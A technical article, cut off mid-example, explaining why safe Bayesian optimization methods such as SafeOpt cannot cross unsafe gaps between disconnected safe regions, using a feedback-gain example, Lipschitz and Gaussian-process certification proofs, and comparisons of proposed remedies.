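# Why single-task safe exploration cannot reach disconnected safe regions, and the methods proposed to cross the gap

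## Safe exploration, safe sets and disconnected safe regions

Safe exploration means learning about an unknown system by testing it, while avoiding tests that violate a safety constraint. It matters when a bad test can do real damage. For example, a physician choosing electrical stimulation patterns for a patient with a spinal cord injury cannot try them at random, because some cause pain. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) used this case to introduce SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm in the field. Similarly, an engineer tuning a drone's controller cannot know before running it which settings would send the drone towards a person at high speed.

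Safe exploration usually starts from a few settings that people already trust and works outwards. If dangerous settings separate the safe ones into groups, the search stays in the group where it began.

An *input* x is what the experimenter sets before a test, such as a controller gain or a stimulation pattern. The *safety function* q assigns each input a number, such as the smallest distance between a robot and a wall during the test. An input is safe when q(x) is at least a fixed *threshold* T, and the *true safe set* contains all safe inputs. q is unknown to the learner, which can only measure it, with noise, at the inputs it tests. If there are several constraints, each has its own function and threshold, and a safe input must satisfy all of them.

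*Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) distinguishes safety constraints from feasibility constraints, which describe whether a solution is of practical use. Testing an infeasible input has no serious consequences, whereas testing an unsafe one may break the equipment or injure someone. Their definition also includes a budget of failures, the number of unsafe tests the experimenter will tolerate, which much of the field sets to zero.

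### The exploration loop

Nearly all the algorithms in this field run the same loop:

1. The learner receives a *safe seed*, a small set of inputs known to be safe.
2. It fits a statistical model of q to all the measurements so far.
3. From the model it computes the *certified safe set*, the inputs it can currently show to be safe with high confidence.
4. It chooses one input from the certified safe set and tests it.
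5. It adds the result to its data and goes back to step 2.

The seed cannot be empty, because the learner would then have nowhere safe to run its first test. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) still states this requirement. In practice the seed comes from a domain expert, a simulator or a few cautious experiments, and it need not perform well. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a mobile robot, for which a controller that barely moves the robot is enough.

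Step 4 depends on the learner's goal. *Safe Bayesian optimization* aims to find the safe input with the highest reward. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes a typical way to choose the next input. Within the certified safe set, the algorithm marks potential maximizers, which might turn out to be the best input, and potential expanders, which might allow it to certify new inputs once measured. It then tests the most uncertain input from either group, and continues until it can find no new safe inputs or no further improvement is possible.

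The aim of *safe active learning* is to model some output y accurately over the whole safe part of the input space. *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Schreiter et al., 2015) gave an early version and tried it on the task of holding up an inverted pendulum. The learner tests the certified input with the highest predictive entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the result. For the models described below, the entropy is ½ log(2πeσ²(x)), where σ²(x) is the predicted variance, so the learner picks the certified input with the largest variance.

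Optimization and active learning share step 3. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (Li, Duennbier and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how far a learner can get, and the analysis applies to both aims because it does not depend on the rule for choosing the next test. A better rule for choosing among certified inputs does not help if no input in the second group is ever certified.

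### Gaussian processes and the certification rule

The model in step 2 is usually a *Gaussian process* (GP), a probability model over functions that gives a mean and an uncertainty at every input. Before any data arrive, the mean is typically zero and the uncertainty is the same at every input. The *kernel* κ(x, x′) sets how strongly the function's values at x and x′ vary together. Common kernels depend only on the distance between the two inputs and shrink towards zero as it grows. The *length scale* is the distance over which the correlation fades. A measurement therefore changes the prediction substantially at nearby inputs but hardly at all at distant ones.

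Suppose the learner has tested N inputs and recorded the noisy safety values z = (z₁, …, z_N). Write c(x) for the column of covariances κ(x₁, x), …, κ(x_N, x) between the tested inputs and a new input x, K for the N × N table of covariances among the tested inputs, v for the variance of the noise and I for the identity matrix. The updated, or posterior, mean and variance at x are

μ(x) = c(x)ᵀ (K + vI)⁻¹ z

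σ²(x) = κ(x, x) − c(x)ᵀ (K + vI)⁻¹ c(x)

The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance starts at its prior value κ(x, x) and falls by an amount that depends on where the learner has tested, not on the measured values z. For a fixed kernel, a very reassuring measurement therefore reduces the uncertainty around it no more than a worrying one would.

The learner certifies x when

μ(x) − √β σ(x) ≥ T

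where β is a number that the experimenter picks to set the level of caution. With √β = 2, the threshold must lie at least two standard deviations below the predicted mean. A normal distribution has about 97.7% of its probability above that point, so the model gives every certified input at least a 97.7% chance of satisfying the constraint. That figure is per constraint. With three constraints that the learner models independently, the guaranteed level is 0.977³, or about 93%.

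An example with one measurement shows how strict the rule is. Suppose the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.01, the threshold is 0 and √β = 2, and the learner has measured z = 1 at one input. A second input with correlation 0.9 to the first has a mean of 0.891 and a standard deviation of 0.445, so its lower bound is 0.001 and it barely passes. An input with correlation 0.5 has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.87, so its lower bound is −1.24. The learner is not allowed to test this input, even though the model gives it a 72% chance of being safe.

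These percentages apply to one input at a time, and a run of many tests gives many chances to fail. Sui and colleagues therefore let β grow with the number of tests, so that a single small failure probability covers the whole run. The percentages also depend on the kernel. The experimenter has to choose its length scale in advance or fit it to the small seed dataset, and if the length scale is too long, the learner certifies inputs as safe without good grounds.

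### Connected components and a worked example

Two safe inputs belong to the same *connected component* of the true safe set when a continuous path joins them without leaving the set. Each component is a *safe region*, and the unsafe inputs that separate two regions form an *unsafe gap*. With one tunable parameter, the regions are intervals, and any unsafe values between two safe values put them in different regions. With two or more parameters, a path may go around the unsafe inputs, so an unsafe patch in the middle of the space does not necessarily create a second region.

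A small feedback loop makes this concrete. Engineers judge whether such a loop is stable from its characteristic polynomial: disturbances die out when every root has a negative real part. Take a loop with the polynomial

s² + (k² − 1)s + 1

where k is the gain to be tuned. A second-order polynomial with leading coefficient 1 is stable exactly when its other two coefficients are positive, a standard fact that Bu, Mesbahi and Mesbahi (2019), in *On Topological Properties of the Set of Stabilizing Feedback Gains*, use in their proofs. The last coefficient here is 1, so everything depends on k² − 1, which is positive when k is below −1 or above 1. At k = 2 the roots are about −0.38 and −2.62, and the loop settles. At k = 0 both roots have real part 0.5, and any disturbance grows.

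Now let the safety function be q(k) = k² − 1 with threshold 0, and allow gains from −3 to 3. The true safe set consists of two regions, [−3, −1] and [1, 3], separated by an unsafe gap of width 2. At −1 and 1 the loop oscillates without growing or settling, and a slightly positive threshold would exclude both points. The example needs the square because, as Bu and colleagues prove, a gain that enters a second-order system linearly has at most one interval of stable values. A squared gain could arise if one knob set the gain of two identical amplifiers in series.

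Suppose the safe seed is k = 2, where q equals 3. The learner certifies gains close to 2, tests them, and gradually extends the safe set up towards 3 and down towards 1. As it nears 1, the measured safety values fall towards zero and the certified safe set stops growing. Small steps cannot reach −2 safely because they would have to pass through the unsafe gap. The engineer could enter −2 as the next test, but the learner has no certificate that it is safe, because all its data lie at least three units away.

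### Where disconnected safe sets occur

The firmest evidence that safe regions can be disconnected comes from control theory, where researchers have counted the regions of stable parameters directly. In *On the Root Invariant Regions Structure for Linear Systems*, Gryazina and Polyak (2005) find that when one gain enters a linear system of order n linearly, the stable gains form at most n/2 intervals, rounded up. Their example of order 8 has four. Bu and colleagues later proved the same bound without assuming that stable and unstable intervals alternate, and gave a counterexample to that assumption. With two tunable coefficients there can be more regions. Gryazina and Polyak analyse a polynomial of degree n with n − 1 separate stability regions.

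The number of components can grow much faster in decentralized control, where each controller sees only its own part of the system. *Escaping Locally Optimal Decentralized Control Polices via Damping* (2019) uses a four-dimensional example whose stabilizing controllers form at least five components. *Aggressive Local Search for Constrained Optimal Control Problems with Many Local Minima* (2019) uses a family of n-dimensional systems with at least as many components as the nth Fibonacci number, so at least 5 in dimension 4 and 89 in dimension 10. Mathematicians built these systems to have many components, so the examples prove that disconnection is possible in ordinary linear systems but give little idea of how often an engineer would encounter it.

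There is less evidence from robots. Sukhija and colleagues tuned an impedance controller, which makes a robot arm respond to a push somewhat like a spring and damper, on a simulated seven-joint arm. Two parameters set the trade-off between accurate tracking and small control inputs. A grid search over both parameters, which the researchers could run only in simulation, showed a safe region disconnected from the rest. After 200 tests, SafeOpt had not entered that region and had barely improved on its starting controller, which was already close to the best in its own region. In a different task on the physical arm, they could not prove that disconnected regions existed. This difficulty is hard to avoid on hardware, because mapping an unsafe gap directly requires tests that safe exploration forbids.

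*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) tuned two feedback gains on a real Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to keep a pole balanced on its end, and found two safe areas. The second area contained a slightly better controller than the first. The map of the two areas comes from the algorithm's own tests, many of which it cut short before anything went wrong, so the map is weaker evidence of a true gap than the grid search on the simulated arm.

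In optimization, a learner that misses a safe region may miss the best safe input. The guarantee for SafeOpt therefore covers only the best input in the *reachable set*, the inputs that the learner can certify by repeated expansion from the seed. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) restricts its target in the same way. In active learning, the learner ends up without an accurate model of the missed region because it never collects data there. According to Li and colleagues, the current remedy is for domain experts to supply safe data from each region separately, which assumes that the experts already know where the regions are.

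Staying in one safe region sometimes loses nothing. *Connectivity of the Feasible and Sublevel Sets of Dynamic Output Feedback Control* (2022) proves that a broad class of robust controllers has at most two connected components, and that a change of the controller's internal coordinates maps one onto the other. This change does not affect the controller's outward behaviour, so a search confined to one component can still find a controller as good as any in the other. Similarly, in the small loop above, k and −k give the same polynomial. A second region is worth entering when it contains a controller that behaves differently from all those in the first.

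### The question

Suppose the safe seed lies in one safe region and an unsafe gap separates that region from a second one. The learner may test only certified inputs, and its data come only from the system it is exploring. What additional information or permission would let it enter the second region safely?

In the feedback loop, information alone can be enough to cross the gap. If the engineer knows beforehand that q depends on k only through k², the kernel can compare squared gains instead of gains. The values of q at 2 and −2 then have correlation 1, so a measurement at 2 also certifies −2. Few real systems have such an exact symmetry, but data from a related system might provide similar, less exact knowledge. Permission could mean being allowed to start an uncertified test and interrupt it before harm occurs, or having a failure budget above zero.

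All of this assumes that the learner can choose any input for its next test. Kim and colleagues distinguish this setting, which they call function exploration, from one in which an agent such as a rover moves through the states it is exploring. The rover must be able to reach a state through safe states and then return, so certifying that the far side of a gap is safe is not enough for the rover to cross it.

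## SafeOpt: why Lipschitz certificates never cross an unsafe gap

SafeOpt relies on a Gaussian process and on a *Lipschitz constant*, an upper bound L on how fast the safety function can change per unit of distance. For any two inputs x and x′,

|q(x) − q(x′)| ≤ L·|x − x′|

If the safety function has Lipschitz constant L, the safety margin at one input shrinks by at most L per unit of distance from that input. SafeOpt uses this bound to certify inputs it has never tested, but the bound also keeps it inside the safe region where it starts.

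### How SafeOpt chooses its tests

In the 2015 version, a single function q is both the reward and the safety function, so the learner tries to maximize q without testing any input where q is below T. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, separated the two and allowed several safety functions. Both versions work on a finite set of inputs, usually a grid.

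For each input x, the learner keeps a lower bound ℓ(x) and an upper bound u(x) on q(x), computed as the Gaussian process mean minus or plus √β standard deviations. After each measurement, it keeps only the overlap of the old interval and the new one, so the bounds never loosen. Each round has four steps.

1. The learner certifies an input x if some input x′ from the previous certified set satisfies ℓ(x′) − L·|x − x′| ≥ T.
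2. It marks as potential maximizers the certified inputs whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the certified set.
3. It marks as potential expanders the certified inputs that would certify something new if q turned out to be as high there as the upper bound allows. Formally, u(x) − L·|x − x″| ≥ T for at least one uncertified x″.
4. Among all the marked inputs, it tests the one with the widest interval between ℓ and u.

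Step 1 differs from the certification rule in the previous section, which uses the Gaussian process's lower bound at x itself. Sui and colleagues mention that rule as a variant, and *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses it to do without L.

In the feedback loop with q(k) = k² − 1 and gains from −3 to 3, the slope 2k never exceeds 6 in size, so L = 6 is a valid Lipschitz constant. Suppose the current interval for q(2) is 2.4 to 3.6. The lower bound certifies all gains within 2.4/6 = 0.4 of 2, down to 1.6. The upper bound would certify gains down to 1.4, so the gain 2 is a potential expander, and testing it again may enlarge the certified set. Once the learner knows that q(2) = 3, the certified set reaches down to 1.5.

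SafeOpt keeps a separate set of expanders so that it also tests low-reward inputs at the edge of the certified set, which might allow it to certify new ones. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tests the certified input with the highest upper bound. That rule sometimes ignored these edge inputs, never expanded past them, and got stuck at a local optimum.

### The reachable set and the guarantee

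To say what SafeOpt achieves, Sui and colleagues first ask what a learner could certify if it knew q up to an error of ε at every input in a set S. The answer is the *one-step reachability operator*:

R_ε(S) = S together with every x for which some x′ in S satisfies q(x′) − ε − L·|x − x′| ≥ T

Applying the operator again to the enlarged set gives the inputs reachable in two steps, and so on. On a finite grid, the set eventually stops growing. The final set, written R̄_ε(S₀) for a safe seed S₀, is the reachable set.

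The main theorem assumes that L is correct, that every input in the seed is safe, and that β is large enough for the confidence intervals to hold. For any accuracy ε and failure probability δ, two statements then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Every input that SafeOpt tests is safe.
- After at most t* tests, SafeOpt can name an input whose value is within ε of the best value in R̄_ε(S₀).

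The number t* is the smallest t for which

t / (β_t γ_t) ≥ C·(|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1) / ε²

Here γ_t is the most information that t measurements can give about q, C depends only on the noise, and |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of inputs that would be reachable with perfect measurements. The bound on search time grows with the number of reachable inputs, and halving ε makes it at least four times as large.

The best safe input overall may be much better than the one SafeOpt returns. In a test on 100 random functions over a 50 × 50 grid, Sui and colleagues also ran GP-UCB, a standard optimizer that ignores safety. On average it found inputs with higher values than the best reachable one, but it also tested unsafe inputs. Unsafe gaps may not account for all of that difference, since the reachable set can also be smaller than the safe region around the seed.

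### Every certificate covers a whole segment

Suppose that the learner certifies x from x′, so that q(x′) − L·|x − x′| ≥ T. Take any point z on the straight segment between them. Since z is no farther from x′ than x is,

q(z) ≥ q(x′) − L·|z − x′| ≥ q(x′) − L·|x − x′| ≥ T

Every point on the segment is therefore safe, so the segment connects x′ to x within the true safe set and both points lie in the same safe region. SafeOpt replaces q(x′) with the lower bound ℓ(x′). When the bound is valid, this only makes the condition harder to meet. Repeating the argument for each new certificate shows that every certified input lies in a safe region that contains a seed.

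The proof does not depend on the width of the gap, so a gap of a thousandth of a unit stops SafeOpt just as a gap of width 2 does. A coarse grid does not help either. Even if the whole gap falls between two neighbouring grid points, the inequality still holds for the values between them and rules out certifying one point from the other.

The segment proof does not depend on the exact form of the Lipschitz condition. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that one can replace L·|x − x′| with any continuous, strictly increasing function of the distance that is zero at distance zero. The proof still works because z is at least as close to x′ as x is.

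This result requires a convex domain, meaning one that contains the whole segment between any two of its inputs. In a U-shaped domain whose bend is unsafe, the two arms are separate safe regions, but their tips may be close together in a straight line. A certificate can extend from one tip to the other because the segment between them runs outside the domain and so contains no unsafe inputs.

The proof also assumes a single safety function. With several, the learner can cross an unsafe gap, because the rule of Berkenkamp and colleagues requires a certificate for each constraint but lets the certificates start from different inputs. Suppose that L = 1, both thresholds are 0, and the safe seeds are the inputs 0 and 10. The first safety function equals 6 at input 0, which guarantees the first constraint from −6 to 6. The second equals 6 at input 10, which guarantees the second constraint from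 4 to 16. The learner can therefore certify every input from 4 to 6. But the second constraint may fail at 2.5 and the first at 7.5, so the inputs around 5 may form a separate safe region with an unsafe gap on each side.

This exception needs certificates from both sides. On a line, a learner that starts in one safe region has all its data on the same side of the gap, so certifying a point beyond the gap would require each constraint to hold across the whole gap. With two or more parameters, one safe region could curve around another and provide certificates from several directions. A learner that uses the smallest safety margin as its single safety function loses this possibility, so the segment proof applies in full.

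### The feedback loop, step by step

In the loop, with perfect measurements, a test at gain k certifies gains down to k − (k² − 1)/6. Starting from k = 2 and always testing the lowest certified gain gives the following run:

| Gain tested | q(k) | Certified radius, q(k)/6 | New lower edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.208 | 1.292 |
| 1.292 | 0.668 | 0.111 | 1.180 |
| 1.180 | 0.393 | 0.066 | 1.115 |
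| 1.115 | 0.243 | 0.040 | 1.074 |

Each test multiplies the distance between the edge and 1 by (5 − k)/6. For gains between 1 and 3, this factor lies between 1/3 and 2/3, so the distance keeps shrinking but stays positive, and the edge never passes 1. In the other direction, the test at 2 certifies gains up to 2.5, and a test at 2.5 certifies the rest of the range up to 3.

Noise stops the learner earlier. If it can learn q only up to an error of 0.1, the lower edge cannot pass the gain where k² − 1 = 0.1, which is about 1.049. A coarse grid can stop it even sooner. With grid points 0.1 apart and perfect measurements, the learner stops at 1.2, because the certified radius there is only 0.073 and doesn't reach the next grid point.

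The effect of the grid grows with the number of parameters, because a grid of manageable size becomes coarser. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used SafeOpt to tune control policies with six and eight parameters for two simulated robots. SafeOpt hardly explored, which they attribute to the coarse grid. Early stalling is therefore weak evidence of an unsafe gap, because the learner may have run out of grid points it can certify as safe.

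### Why a better rule does not help

The segment proof applies to SafeOpt's way of certifying inputs. No other algorithm could certify inputs beyond the first region from the same data and the same L either, because another function, unsafe everywhere beyond that region, fits the data equally well.

Let A be the safe region that contains the seed, and let r be a rival function that equals q inside A. Outside A, r(x) equals T minus L times the distance from x to A. Under r, every input outside A is unsafe, including all of the second region.

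The rival r also obeys the Lipschitz constant L. It does so inside A because q does, and outside A because the distance to A changes by at most one unit per unit of movement. If one input is inside A and the other is outside, the segment between them has a last point in A. There q must equal T, since otherwise points slightly farther along would also be safe and belong to A. The two parts of r therefore meet at T, and r changes along the segment by at most L times its length.

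In the feedback loop, the rival function r(k) is k² − 1 for gains of 1 or more and 6(k − 1) for gains below 1. No test at a gain of 1 or more can distinguish r from the true safety function. At a gain of −2, however, the true safety value is 3, while r is −18.

Suppose an algorithm guarantees a failure probability of at most δ for every function with Lipschitz constant L. If r were the true function, any test outside A would be a failure, so the algorithm would leave A with probability at most δ. As long as it stays in A, it receives the same measurements under q as under r and makes the same choices, so it also leaves A with probability at most δ under q. This holds for any rule for choosing tests, even with unlimited data and computing time.

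Sui and colleagues state a similar limit without proof. They write that it is "easy to see" that no algorithm that can learn the function only up to ε will ever establish an input outside R̄_ε(S₀) as safe. We can prove this for learners that know only L with a similar rival function. On the reachable set, the rival equals the larger of q − ε and T, and everywhere else it takes the lowest values that L permits. It differs from q by at most ε on the reachable set and makes every other input unsafe. This limit is stricter than the one above, because the reachable set can be smaller than the safe region.

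However, the sentence is too broad as a statement about all algorithms. The variant in the same paper that also certifies inputs by their own Gaussian process bounds is not confined to the reachable set. Its guarantee on the number of tests therefore depends on the size of the whole grid, not the size of the reachable set.

The rival functions are consistent with L, but they may conflict with other things the learner knows. In the loop, the slope of r jumps from 6 to 2 at k = 1, so a learner that knows q is perfectly smooth can rule out this particular rival. SafeOpt assumes some smoothness through its kernel, but it doesn't use the kernel to extend certificates from one input to another. The argument therefore shows what a learner can do with a Lipschitz constant alone, not what it can infer from a kernel.

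### What happens when the constant is wrong

Everything so far assumes a correct L. If L is too small, the learner claims too large a safe radius. With L = 1, a test at k = 2 gives a radius of 3 and certifies every gain from −1 to 3, including the entire unsafe gap. The learner reaches the edge of the second region only because it also counts the gains in between as safe, and it may well test one of them next.

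A smaller error in L takes longer to show. With L = 3, the test at 2 certifies gains from 1 to 3, all of which are safe. When the learner then tests 3, where q is 8, it certifies a radius of 2.67, which reaches down to a gain of 0.33, where the loop is unstable. In this example, any constant below 4 eventually certifies unsafe gains, although the first few tests may certify only safe ones.

Too large a constant slows exploration but does not endanger safety. With L = 60, the test at 2 certifies only gains within 0.05 of it, so on a grid with spacing 0.1 the learner never gets past its seed. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, call L a difficult tuning parameter. They tested SafeOpt on a function whose best reachable input lay beyond a stretch where q came very close to the threshold. SafeOpt took longer to cross that stretch when L was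 too low or too high.

An engineer cannot simply measure L first because, as Fiedler and colleagues point out, the tests needed to estimate it must themselves be safe. The steepest slope in the safe data gives only a lower bound on L, and the function may be much steeper where the learner has not sampled.

The function is often steepest at unsafe inputs. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system whose state is multiplied by a number a at every time step. With a = 0.9999, a disturbance of size 1 dies out, shrinking to about 0.00005 after 100,000 steps. With a = 1.0001, it grows without limit and reaches about 22,000 in the same number of steps. A Lipschitz constant that is valid for the whole domain has to account for this sharp change, so it can be far larger than the learner needs within the safe region. Tokmak and colleagues therefore divide the domain into small cubes around the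 tested inputs and use a separate constant in each. This lets the learner take longer steps, but it still cannot cross the gap because the segment proof applies within every cube.

### The second constant: the norm

SafeOpt also needs to know a bound B on the *norm* of q in the kernel's function space in advance. The factor β, which sets the width of the confidence intervals, depends on B. Roughly, the norm measures how much a function varies by the standards of that kernel, so a function with sharp wiggles has a larger norm than a flat one.

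Fiedler and colleagues find no practical way to derive B from what an engineer knows about a system. The original paper's formula for β is also so cautious that, as far as they know, every implementation has replaced it with a rule of thumb, such as two, three or four standard deviations, and so lost the theoretical guarantee.

To see how much this matters, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on every function. For the three versions with a stated norm, they used a newer, tighter formula for β.

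| Version | Runs that never started | Runs with unsafe tests | Runs with unsafe tests, worst function |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, two standard deviations | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too small) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too large) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% |

Even with the correct norm, almost a third of the runs never started, and doubling the norm raised that share to more than two thirds. The user has to choose the norm, which is hard to interpret, and setting it too low causes unsafe tests while setting it too high stops the search.

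LoSBO, in the last row, is the algorithm that Fiedler and colleagues propose instead. It takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. If a test at x′ returns the measurement y and the noise never exceeds E, LoSBO certifies every x with

y − E − L·|x − x′| ≥ T

If L and E are correct, this rule never certifies an unsafe input, so its safety is certain, not just probable. The Gaussian process only helps choose among the certified inputs. LoSBO has no guarantee on how much it will explore. Its certificates also cover whole segments, so it cannot cross a gap.

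Two features of these experiments favour the algorithms. Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the true function on a fine grid and added 10%, which an engineer cannot do for an unknown system. In the general set-up of their comparisons, they also drew the seed from the safe interval containing the global maximum. The results therefore show how well a learner explores that interval, but not how much it loses by starting in another.

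Tokmak and colleagues keep the norm but estimate it from the data. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements so far, computes their norms, and takes a value near the top of the list as its bound. When they tested it on 200 functions with known norms, the bound was too low twice, well within the 10% they allowed. The guarantee requires the norm of the true function to come from the same distribution as the norms of the random ones, which they acknowledge is a prior assumption about q. This assumption matters a great deal for a gap, because measurements from one region cannot confirm that q behaves typically beyond it.

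### A distance that can jump the gap

Tokmak and colleagues also replace L and the ordinary distance. Their certificates use the norm bound B and a distance computed from the kernel κ:

d(x, x′)² = κ(x, x) + κ(x′, x′) − 2κ(x, x′)

The new condition is ℓ(x′) − B·d(x, x′) ≥ T. If the kernel decreases as two inputs move apart, d increases with the distance between them. Any point z on the segment between x and x′ is then no farther from x′ under d than x is, so the segment proof still holds.

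The argument fails for a periodic kernel, which describes functions that repeat after a fixed interval p. Here κ(x, x + p) equals κ(x, x), so the distance d between x and x + p is zero, and a certificate at x extends in full to x + p, whatever lies between them. The symmetric kernel from the previous section, which compares squared gains, likewise puts 2 and −2 at distance zero. In both cases the experimenter has assumed in advance that the two inputs behave alike. The rival function is neither periodic nor symmetric, so this assumption rules it out. If the assumption is wrong, the learner will still certify the distant input, with no data from near it.

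Sui and colleagues allow any distance measure in their definition of the reachability operator, so the operator does not in itself rule out crossing an unsafe gap. The limit comes from choosing a distance that grows along a straight line, which is the usual choice in practice. Newer guarantees keep the same form. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, from December 2025, handles much more irregular noise than SafeOpt does, but its guarantee still covers only the reachable set, which it defines with the kernel distance. Bottero and colleagues remove L from the definition and build the reachable set from Gaussian process bounds, but they also prove convergence only to the best input within that set.

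### One seed per region

The usual remedy is to provide a safe seed in every region, which SafeOpt can use without modification because S₀ can contain any number of inputs. In the feedback loop, seeds at 2 and −2 would let the certified set grow from 2 towards 1 and from −2 towards −1. With a single safety function, the reachable set for several seeds is the union of the reachable sets for each seed.

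The seed usually comes from an expert or a simulator, and either is more likely to supply one cautious setting than a complete list of safe regions. An expert may have experience only with the kind of controller people normally use, and if a simulation reliably showed every safe region, much of the work of safe exploration would already be done. According to Fiedler and colleagues, a seed of a single input is common in the literature.

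Some of the decentralized control systems in the previous section have at least 89 separate regions with only ten dimensions. If an engineer supplies seeds for 20 of them, SafeOpt cannot find the others, and its output does not indicate that they exist.

Including an unsafe point as a seed is worse than leaving out a safe one. SafeOpt initially sets the lower bound at every seed to T, so it treats each seed as safe before measuring there. Its guarantee assumes that all the seeds are safe, and a mistaken one can lead directly to an unsafe test. An engineer who adds seeds in unfamiliar regions to widen the search takes this risk with each one.

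## The Gaussian process bound: how far safety confidence reaches from the data

Many algorithms do not use a Lipschitz constant and instead certify each input x by the Gaussian process's lower bound, μ(x) − √β σ(x). The segment proof does not apply to them, because certifying x this way does not establish that the inputs between x and the nearest test are safe. In principle, the learner could certify an input on the far side of an unsafe gap without certifying the gap.

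This rarely happens with the usual kernels. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* already noted that, with typical kernels, inputs can be certified as safe only near past tests. Li and colleagues later proved a theorem that quantifies how near they must be.

At an input far from all the data, the posterior mean and standard deviation stay near their prior values. If T is 0, that input has about a 50% chance of being safe under the model, well below the 97.7% that √β = 2 requires.

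### The theorem and its assumptions

Suppose the learner has N noisy measurements, and x is a new input whose covariance with every tested input is at most δ. (In this section δ is a covariance, not a failure probability.) As before, v is the noise variance. Write κ₀ for the prior variance κ(x, x). Theorem 4.2 of Li and colleagues bounds the probability of safety that the model assigns to x:

P(q(x) ≥ T) ≤ Φ( (Nδ/v − T) / √(κ₀ − Nδ²/v) )

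Here Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a. The learner certifies x only if the model's probability is at least Φ(√β), which requires the fraction inside Φ to be at least √β.

The theorem makes six assumptions:

- The prior mean is zero everywhere.
- The kernel is *stationary*, meaning that it depends only on the displacement between two inputs, and its variance κ₀ is at most 1.
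- The noise is Gaussian with a variance v above zero.
- The measurements have a mean square of at most 1. Data scaled to mean 0 and variance 1 satisfy this.
- The kernel's correlation weakens with distance. For every δ above zero, there is a distance r beyond which the covariance is at most δ.
- δ is smaller than √(κ₀v/N), which keeps the quantity under the square root positive.

The fifth assumption links each covariance threshold δ to a distance r. If δ is small enough to rule out certification, the learner cannot certify any input that is at least r away from every test.

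The theorem is about the confidence that the formulas produce from the data, so it holds even if the kernel describes the system poorly. Nothing in the list requires q to be a typical function for the kernel. When there are several constraints, an input needs a certificate for each, so one constraint that fails the bound is enough to exclude the input.

Some learners require the noisy measurement itself to clear the threshold, for instance because a sensor reading can trigger an emergency stop. This requirement adds v to the variance and shrinks the certified set, so the theorem also applies to these learners.

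### The proof

The proof bounds the mean from above and the variance from below.

The posterior mean is μ(x) = c(x)ᵀ(K + vI)⁻¹z. A covariance matrix such as K has no negative eigenvalues, so every eigenvalue of K + vI is at least v. Its inverse can therefore lengthen a vector by a factor of at most 1/v. The vector c(x) has N entries of size at most δ, so its length is at most √N·δ. The length of z is at most √N by assumption. Multiplying the three bounds gives

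|μ(x)| ≤ √N·δ · (1/v) · √N = Nδ/v

The same reasoning limits how much the data can reduce the variance:

c(x)ᵀ(K + vI)⁻¹c(x) ≤ (√N·δ)²/v = Nδ²/v

The posterior variance is therefore at least κ₀ − Nδ²/v.

The model's probability that x is safe equals Φ((μ(x) − T)/σ(x)). Substituting the largest possible mean and the smallest possible standard deviation gives the theorem.

This last step is valid only if T is at most Nδ/v. If T is larger, the numerator is negative, and dividing it by a smaller number lowers the ratio instead of raising it, so the formula can give a value that is too low. The conclusion still holds, because the true probability is then below one half and no learner with a positive √β would certify x.

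### When every unseen input counts as safe

A suitable δ does not exist for every threshold. As δ shrinks to zero, the bound tends to Φ(−T/√κ₀), which is the probability of safety that the model assigns before seeing any data. If this prior probability is below the required Φ(√β), some small δ keeps the bound below it too. Corollary 4.3 gives the two cases in which this works:

- T is zero or positive, and √β is positive.
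- T is negative, and √β is larger than |T|/√κ₀.

In the remaining case, the threshold lies so far below the prior mean that the learner classifies an input as safe unless there is evidence against it. With κ₀ = 1, √β = 2 and T = −2.5, the lower bound at any input far from all the data is −2, which is above the threshold, so the learner certifies all such inputs as safe. Li and colleagues set this case aside as irrelevant to safe learning. One of their engine benchmarks requires a normalized temperature of at most 1, which corresponds to T = −1 after a change of sign. With √β = 2, this benchmark falls under the second case of the corollary.

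An engineer can create the excluded case by accident. In the feedback loop with q(k) = k² − 1, suppose the seed gains are 1.9, 2 and 2.1, with safety values 2.61, 3 and 3.41. If the engineer subtracts the mean of these values (3.01) and divides by their standard deviation (0.33), as is common before fitting a Gaussian process, the threshold of 0 becomes −9.2. With κ₀ = 1 and a short length scale, the learner then certifies the unstable gain 0 as safe. It may also test this gain early, because it prioritizes inputs with high uncertainty. Dividing the values by a constant without subtracting their mean keeps the threshold at 0 and avoids the problem.

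### The worked example

Li and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the one-dimensional safety function

q(x) = sin(10x³ − 5x − 10) + x²/3 − 1/2

and the threshold T = 0. The learner has N = 10 measurements from one safe region, with noise variance v = 0.01. It uses a Matérn-5/2 kernel, which describes functions that are smooth enough to have two derivatives. With r for the distance in length scales, the kernel is

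κ(r) = (1 + √5·r + 5r²/3)·e^(−√5·r)

The prior variance is 1, and fitting the kernel to the data gives a length scale of about 0.1256.

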